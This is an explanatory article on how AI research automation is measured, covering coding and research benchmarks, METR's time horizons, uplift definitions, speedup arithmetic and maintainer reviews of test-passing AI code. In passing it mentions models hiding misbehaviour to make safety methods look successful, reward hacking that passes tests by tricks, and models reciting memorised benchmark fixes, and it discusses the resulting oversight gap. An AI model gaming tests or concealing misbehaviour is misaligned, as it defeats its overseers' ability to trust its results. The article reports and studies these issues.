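# Benchmark scores and measured speedups of AI research work

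## What the different measures claim to measure

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to think up ideas, write and run experiments, and interpret the results, with the aim of building better AI systems. The companies with the leading models are openly pursuing it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues report in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). It is hard to tell how far along the companies are, partly because the available measures track different things. In early 2025, two of them seemed to contradict each other.

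One measure was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems ("issues") that programmers have since fixed in open-source Python projects. The model receives the project as it stood just before the fix and writes its own fix, which a program then checks by running the tests that came with the human one. Around the start of 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the problems. No model had yet passed 50%. The other measure was an experiment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet or its successor, 3.7.

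Both results can be right. A model may complete half of a list of well-specified repairs by itself and still slow down an expert who already knows the code. By February 2026, METR (2026), the nonprofit that ran the slowdown experiment, thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, though it considered its new data unreliable. Even with newer results, a score on a set of tasks does not by itself show how fast AI research is going, which is what people are worried about.

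### Why people worry about research automation

If AI speeds up AI research, the result is better AI, which may speed up the research again. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 rules for assessing dangerous capabilities, warned that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Transformer's 2025 explainer *When AI starts writing itself* quotes that passage and reports widely varying guesses about the size of the effect. Research based on interviews with AI researchers put the possible increase in the pace of progress at between two and twenty times. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research has suggested that a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within one year is possible. In some economic models, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, many years of progress at the current rate happen in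 months. All of these are extrapolations, and there is no past case to check them against.

Chan and colleagues give two reasons why faster AI research could be harmful, even though speed is not harmful in itself. First, it could bring dangerous capabilities before the defences against them. There is some reason to expect this, because safety is harder to measure than capability. A model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful, and work is hard to automate without a trustworthy measure of success. Second, people and institutions, such as workers who need retraining and legislators, do not speed up when research does.

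Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments per day for somebody to review. If each new model is a bigger jump than the last, each decision to build one also carries higher stakes. Meanwhile, a company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to notice errors.

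Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents (models that complete tasks in steps, using tools such as code interpreters) leave extensive logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way that no human employee would accept. Agents can also review each other's work and free up human time for checking, though companies might use that time to make models more capable instead. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is larger, and they criticize the lack of research, since hardly anyone has collected the data needed to find out.

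Sceptics of a runaway loop mostly point to limited computing power ("compute"). Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort would be useful but would not by itself produce enormous progress, because testing ideas requires chips. Davidson called limited compute the strongest objection to his own scenario. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has pressed a second objection, that AI systems will run short of data about the real world. Davidson finds this less convincing for AI research, where the companies themselves generate much of the relevant data. The compute objection matters more here because, if it is right, researchers could become much faster without research speeding up much, and any measurement has to account for that.

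### From a finished task to faster AI progress

At least five different claims lie between a benchmark score and a dangerous pace of progress:

1. A model can do a task.
2. A person who uses the model saves time on their tasks (speed uplift).
3. A researcher who uses it produces more useful research (researcher uplift).
4. The company's research as a whole moves faster than it would without AI, given the same staff and compute (research speedup).
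5. The company's models improve faster (capability growth rate).

A gain on one of these measures does not imply an equal gain on the next, because it can shrink at any step and occasionally grows.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate how much time a model saves someone. Benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained, as Becker and colleagues point out. They require little background knowledge of the project, and a program grades them, so qualities that a program cannot check do not count. In ordinary work, someone has to explain the task to the model, wait, and then read and repair the output, which can take longer than doing the job themselves. Benchmarks also mainly cover software engineering and test little of the work of deciding which ideas are worth trying. Scores can understate the time saved when a useful answer fails the grading. Anthropic found cases in which Claude had solved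 the problem but failed tests written around the original programmer's solution. Benchmarks also give no credit for an answer that is 80% right, even though a person can finish it.

Next, saving time on some tasks has to turn into more research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked through what this implies for a figure that Anthropic had published: in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which

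research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. More code raises output, but by less and less as long as everything else stays put. If β is one half and AI helps with nothing except code, then eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research.

That is already a large reduction, and it assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, which may not be true. AI-written code can be wordier, and some of it serves purposes nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. But AI also helps researchers with work other than coding. If everything else went just 1.3 times faster, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate for the effect of coding agents alone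 is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

Now suppose that researchers really are 2.8 times as productive. The company's research does not go 2.8 times faster, because experiments run on chips and the chips have not sped up. The usual rule of thumb here comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is a Claude model that Anthropic was using internally in spring 2026). Greenblatt takes research speed to be proportional to

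(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the speed, and 4 times the labour gives about 2.15. The exponents are one person's judgement. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible values for the labour exponent, and with those, 4 times the labour gives from 1.5 to 2.6 times the speed.

In this formula, four times the labour means that everyone does everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. It does not mean that AI does three quarters of the work, or that there are four times as many people, which would help much less because a large team has to divide the work and keep its members informed. People who report a "4x productivity gain" may mean any of these, and Redwood Research's post largely criticizes Anthropic for publishing such a figure without saying which it meant.

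The last step accounts for the fact that models improve both because researchers find better methods and because companies train them with more compute. Greenblatt credits methods with about two thirds of progress and larger training runs with the rest. AI help with research speeds up only the part that comes from methods, so a fourfold gain in labour, which becomes a 2.15-fold gain in research, makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. The same arithmetic turns Kwa's 2.8 into about 1.5, so in that example, eight times as much code corresponds to models improving about one and a half times as fast.

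Estimates differ on how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt's constants give a little over 5 times as much. By Greenblatt's reading, the figure is about 8 times in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which means about 40 times if its staff survey's figure of 4 is the one intended. Greenblatt very much doubts this, unless the survey mostly reflected a general mood. Because of these differences, two people could agree about how productive researchers are and still disagree about whether a company is close to a dangerous pace of progress.

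Another approach infers the gain in research labour from the overall rate of progress. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. Its main finding was that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, uses this finding to estimate the gain in labour. Cotra reasons that if overall progress doubled because of better methods, the methods must have been improving two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better methods, the gain in labour is the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster.

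This is much higher than Kwa's estimate for the middle of the year. AI improved between the two dates, but the direction of the calculation also contributes to the difference. Each step forwards shrinks the number and any error in it, while each step backwards enlarges both, so a range of two to three becomes a range of four to nine. The backward calculation also depends on how much of the doubling is due to AI. METR put the share at 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, arguing that a company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that this compute deserves part of the credit. If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's tenfold figure is too high.

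### Old tasks, new tasks and value

"Saving time" is a complicated idea because people who get a faster tool change what they do all day. A May 2026 note from METR separates three quantities, and *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) works out the mathematics behind this distinction.

- Speed uplift on old tasks: take the tasks a person did before AI, and divide the time they took then by the time they would take with AI.
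- Speed uplift on new tasks: take the tasks the person does now that AI is available, and divide the time they would take without AI by the time they take with it.
- Value uplift: divide the value of what the person produces with AI by the value of what they produced without it in the same number of hours, letting them choose their tasks freely both times.

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day, writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a code project). Each document or pull request takes an hour, and before AI the engineer writes four of each a day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

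The old day's work used to take 8 hours and would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with AI, an uplift of 33% (8/6). The new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without it, an uplift of 50% (12/8). Both figures are correct because they measure the engineer's speedup on different lists of tasks.

The value uplift depends on how we value the work. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other. The old day was then worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one is worth √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a 41% uplift.

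It is no accident that 41 lies between 33 and 50. METR's general result is that

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

and the example is enough to see why. With AI, the engineer could repeat the old mix of work and fit in a third more of everything. If a third more of everything is worth a third more, value must rise by at least 33%, since the engineer will only switch to another mix if it is better still. Now look at it from the other side. Before AI, eight hours would have been enough for two thirds of the new day's work. The engineer could have done that and chose something else, so the old day must have been worth at least two thirds of the new one. Value can't have risen by more than 50%.

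The three figures differ more when the change in speed is larger. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour with it.

| | Pull requests 2× faster | Pull requests 5× faster |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour day before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Eight-hour day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
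| Speed uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value uplift | +41% | +124% |
| Speed uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

Under this particular rule for value, the speedup on the old tasks, the increase in value and the speedup on the new tasks are, respectively, the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of 1 and the speed factor. If pull requests become a hundred times faster, the engineer is about 2 times faster on the old tasks, produces 10 times the value, and is about 50 times faster on the new tasks. The gaps between the three widen as AI gets better, so it matters more which one somebody has measured.

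The argument above for this ordering assumes that the person picks tasks to get the most value out of a fixed number of hours, and that scaling up all the work by some factor scales up its value by the same factor. The ordering also depends on the person knowing how much AI really helps with each task. That is doubtful, because the developers in the 2025 experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People also spend time on AI tools to learn them, or because they expect the next version to be better, and there is no agreed way to divide a working day into tasks. METR accepts that effects like these could be large enough to reverse the ordering.

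The gap between value and speed on new tasks is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the model behind it could produce a working app in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, so the speed uplift is enormous. But he had built practically no apps before, which is good evidence that they were never worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks help to explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity figures grow only modestly.

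Kwa gives examples from research, where colleagues at METR redid a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check, or built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa also offers a way to set a lower bound on the value of such work. If AI makes a task 25 times faster, and a sensible person chooses to spend an hour on it instead of on core code, then the 25 hours of manual work it replaces must be worth at least one hour of core work, or at least 4% as much per hour.

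Most studies come closer to measuring one of the three quantities than the others, though few match one exactly. In the 2025 experiment, developers listed their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so the result is close to the uplift on old tasks, but not identical because AI tools already existed when they drew up the lists. Asking people how long last week's work would have taken without AI gives the uplift on new tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure value separately in a May survey that asked about both speed and what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

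An estimate can also mix the categories unintentionally. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory calculated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found people using Claude for about 11% of the tasks in a standard US catalogue of occupations, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. Because the catalogue describes work as it was before AI, the result looks like an uplift on old tasks, and so like a lower bound on value. METR thinks it is probably too high, because the 80% comes from requests that people chose to bring to Claude, while a catalogue entry such as preparing memos and reports covers many jobs that nobody would bring to it. If people have shifted towards the kind of memo that Claude writes well, the speedup on those requests can be arbitrarily large while adding almost no value.

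## Benchmarks of coding and research tasks

A benchmark avoids the problem of changing tasks by giving every model the same list, which makes it easy to compare this year's models with last year's. But as models improve, the best of them eventually solve nearly everything on the list, and their scores bunch together at the top. Researchers call this saturation, and several of the best-known tests of coding and research had reached it by late 2026.

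### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench of 2023 took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects, but more than half came from just two. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 of the 2,294 problems under Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 386 under SymPy, a library for algebra. Each problem has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the issue. The second set already passes on the old code and is run again to catch fixes that break something else. The model isn't shown the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

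Many of the original problems were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems and released 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The best score rose from about 49% around the start of 2025 to 80.9% in February 2026, but only six points of that rise came in the last six months. OpenAI investigated the slowdown and attributed it largely to the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

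One flaw in the benchmark is that its tests reject some correct answers. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required some detail that a good solution didn't need. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for behavior that the description doesn't ask for. For example, the description of one SymPy problem covers a single bug, but its tests cover three.

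The 59.4% error rate applies to problems OpenAI picked because models tend to fail them, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the leading models were already at 81%. A score well above 84% would be impressive but also suspicious.

There was some reason for suspicion, because the models had seen the answers. The projects are public, and companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of Django. OpenAI then had GPT-5 quiz three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem, over 15 turns each,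 to see what they remembered. All three could recite details of some fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so for one problem when given only its ID.

Bad tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, and nobody knows the size of either effect. The rise from 75% to 81% could therefore reflect better programming or more remembered answers. OpenAI now recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where the same quizzing found fewer and milder leaks and no model could recite a complete fix. The research group Epoch AI still describes the old test in its *SWE-bench Verified*, but labels it "flawed". Even a score free of these problems would not show whether a project's maintainers would want the code, and they reject a good deal of code that passes the tests.

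### METR's time horizon

A percentage correct depends heavily on who picked the problems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR researchers proposed a unit that is easier to interpret, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the calculation:

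1. Skilled people do the tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.
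2. The model tries each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means passing the test by a trick without doing the work.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which comes to the same thing as

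odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and k is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. On a half-hour task the odds are then 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, and on an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. The 80% horizon of this imaginary model is half an hour, only a quarter of its 50% horizon.

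A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project may need much less.

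| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and others | November 2026 (new tasks) | about a work week |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. By early 2026 the pace looked much faster. The post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a sizable fraction of their compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score). The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when press reports of METR's newest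 results again gave a doubling time of 3.6 months.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The next month, an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 made that forecast look much too cautious, as Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

But that estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which is over a year of progress if horizons double every four months, so the measurement could not distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model a year ahead of it. The interval was this wide because Opus 4.6 solved most of the tasks, and estimating the length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that it fails. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks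 of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even this larger suite as nearly saturated.

With so few hard tasks, statistical choices also matter more. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. Fixing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those of older models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

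Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced METR's replacement task suite in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for GPT-6 Astra's work-week figure and adds that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. It is therefore doubtful that the method can still separate the best models precisely. The new tasks extend the scale, but if METR's estimates for the week-long tasks are double the true times, the longest horizons will be roughly doubled too.

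### How far to trust the horizon

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation while allowing for errors in the human times. For example, METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not affect how fast they grow, though an error that grows with task length would. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks look shorter than they should and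 the true growth was faster. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data from METR.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that they are. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Some of the early growth in the chart reflects less improvement than it appears to. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to what METR assumed, so the criticism applies less to the growth since 2025, when the leading models' horizons were already past half an hour.

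Neither check tests whether the horizon carries over to ordinary work, where requests are unclear and standards unwritten. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the 80% success horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart for the same models gives about six and nine hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

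That comparison is probably less damning than it sounds. Naam infers the higher figures from the models' scores on another index; METR did not measure them. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, perhaps because the request makes no sense or a file is missing. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, the imaginary model with a two-hour horizon would have to solve 16 out of every 17 possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. That requires odds of 16 to 1, so its 80% horizon would fall from 30 minutes to seven and a half, even though the model was no worse. If more than a fifth were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. They could account for a large part of the gap, but estimating how much would require knowing how common they are inside the companies.

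### Suites of research tasks

Several suites are designed to test work that is closer to research than fixing bugs is. METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, supplies some of the tasks used to measure the time horizon. Its seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making code run faster on a chip, have no single right answer. The agent starts from a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0. A good solution by an expert scores 1, and an exceptional one can score more than 1.

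In the original study, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours each, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents started quickly but made little use of the extra time. The models are long out of date, but the study still shows how a short test can mislead. Anyone who had run only the two-hour comparison would have concluded that AI was already far better than people at research engineering.

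OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The agent trains a model and submits its predictions, and a program ranks them against the original human entries. The best agent at release, built on o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% with eight. A company that can afford many attempts, and can tell which one is best, would therefore get better results from the same model than the 16.9% figure suggests.

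PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper from scratch, writing all the code itself. OpenAI divided 20 papers into 8,316 separate requirements with help from the papers' authors, and a language model marks the agent's work against them. The best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. Partial credit makes the benchmark more informative than a pass-or-fail test, but the accuracy of the scores depends on the model that does the marking.

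CORE-Bench, from researchers at Princeton University, is easier because the agent gets the original code for each paper. It has to install the code, run it and answer questions about the output, for 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In 2024 the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the researchers' own agent software and 78% with Claude Code. The researchers then checked the remaining failures by hand and found that many had been graded wrongly. Correcting the grading raised the 78% to 95%, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved.

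In all four suites, someone other than the model has chosen the question and decided what counts as a good answer. METR's November update therefore includes a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. There are too few of these judgement tasks to fit a trend.

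### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Since each benchmark is informative only for a while, Epoch AI combines dozens of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles the time horizon, except that the difficulty of a benchmark comes from how models score on it and not from how long people take. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score is

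1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch fits C, D and a to all the known scores at once. A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is, so the index can continue after the old one saturates.

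The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering, which may well matter more to readers interested in research automation. By November, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, listed Astra at 169 and the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Astra's score probably rose because refitting the index can change old scores.

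The index summarizes benchmarks, so even a high score doesn't measure what those benchmarks leave out. Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The index is more useful for judging whether progress has sped up, because it covers a longer period than any one benchmark can. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trends, some straight and some bending upwards, to each of four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

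However, whether a line bends upwards depends on the scale. Stretching the top of any scale turns steady progress into acceleration without changing the ranking of the models. The time horizon's scale is based on human working time and the Epoch index's on the assumed shape of the curve, and Fithian's result shows that these two kinds of scale can disagree. The same caution applies to METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, because it relies on Anthropic's version of such an index.

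### What a saturated benchmark can still show

The formula for the index also explains why scores near the top carry little information. An improvement that lifts a model from 50% to 73% on a benchmark would add only six points if the model had started at 90%, and three if it had started at 95%. On a test with 500 problems, chance can move a score of 95% by about two points either way, and a few faulty problems can obscure any difference that remains. Two models that score 95% and 96% may be equally good, or one may be far better at harder work that the benchmark doesn't test.

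A saturated benchmark still sets a lower limit on ability. A model that scores 95% on CORE-Bench can get other people's research code to run, however many other models can do the same. The benchmark also remains useful for testing models that have not caught up. It can show when a cheaper model, or one that anybody can download, reaches a level that the leading models passed a year ago, or when an update has made a model worse. A contaminated benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified is less useful even for these purposes, because a weak model may have memorized the answers.

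Saturation matters for safety because companies have treated a model's failure on these tasks as reassuring. If a model cannot finish a well-defined research task that would take a person a day, it is unlikely to run a research programme. By August 2026 Anthropic's models had saturated the company's own task-based research evaluations, so the company could no longer make this argument. Passing the evaluations does not show that a model can replace researchers, because the tasks were never hard enough. The company therefore needs other evidence on whether its models can do so, now that the answer has become important.

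One solution is to write harder tasks, though METR's enlarged suite needed replacing within the year. The other is to change the grading. In GDPval, a newer benchmark from OpenAI, professionals write the tasks in private so that models cannot have trained on them, and trained reviewers judge the whole piece of work. OpenAI admits this takes a lot of resources but considers it increasingly necessary.

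## Test-passing code reviewed by human maintainers

Human reviewers can also check code that automated tests have already graded, to measure how much the tests miss. METR has done this twice, first with issues from its 2025 developer trial and then with SWE-bench Verified.

### How much work is left after the tests pass

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes the smaller study, which used 18 issues from two of the projects in the developer trial: 15 from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each issue had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues alone, in a basic agent setup, without seeing the tests the developers had written for their solutions. Its code passed all of those tests 38% of the time.

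METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that the project couldn't merge any of them without substantial extra work.

| Problem found in review | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
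| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these problems. The last column covers only four attempts, so 25% is one attempt, and small differences between the columns are not meaningful. But there is no sign that code that passed the tests was much better documented or formatted than code that failed.

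METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt mergeable, and 42 minutes on average when all 15 attempts are counted. These are rough guesses by people who do not maintain the projects, but they make the slowdown in the developer trial less surprising. An average task took 78 minutes by hand, so if the AI's attempt needs 42 minutes of repair, the developer saves time only if writing the request, waiting and reading the result take less than 36 minutes in total.

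The tasks do not seem to have been unusually hard. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about an hour, which is roughly consistent with passing the tests on 38% of tasks that average 1.3 hours. The standard for success was different. Both projects are large and mature, with strict rules about documentation and testing, and METR notes that plenty of software has looser rules. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, which may have made them harsher.

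### A blind review by maintainers

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR published a larger study that fixed several of these weaknesses. They hired four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes and did not tell the maintainers who had written each one.

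Hiding whether code was written by an AI matters because reviewers treat AI code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked reviewers how readily they would accept changes that had passed a project's automated checks. For every type of change, more respondents marked the AI-written version down than up. For refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), 146 marked it down and 21 marked it up. METR's blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old fix or recognize an AI's style.

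The reviews are also noisy. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had originally merged all of them. Maintainers disagree with each other, and reviewing an old issue in an old version of the code is awkward, especially without the project's usual automated checks. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of bad code than it may seem. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68.

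Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 out of 100 problems and the maintainers accept 24 of those fixes, an uncorrected gap of 36 points. If the maintainers accept only 68% of fixes that are good enough, then about 35 of the fixes were probably good enough (24/0.68), and the gap shrinks to about 25 points.

The real results were close to this example. Merge rates were 34.9 points below test scores before the correction and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7. Even allowing for noise, roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code, which nobody can check directly. METR also tried a looser standard that depends less on this assumption, counting a fix as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.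 About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, and the models' success rate was still 23.8 points below their test scores without any correction.

The gap would probably be different in other projects, because it varied within METR's data. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 points for pytest, which had only one reviewer.

 

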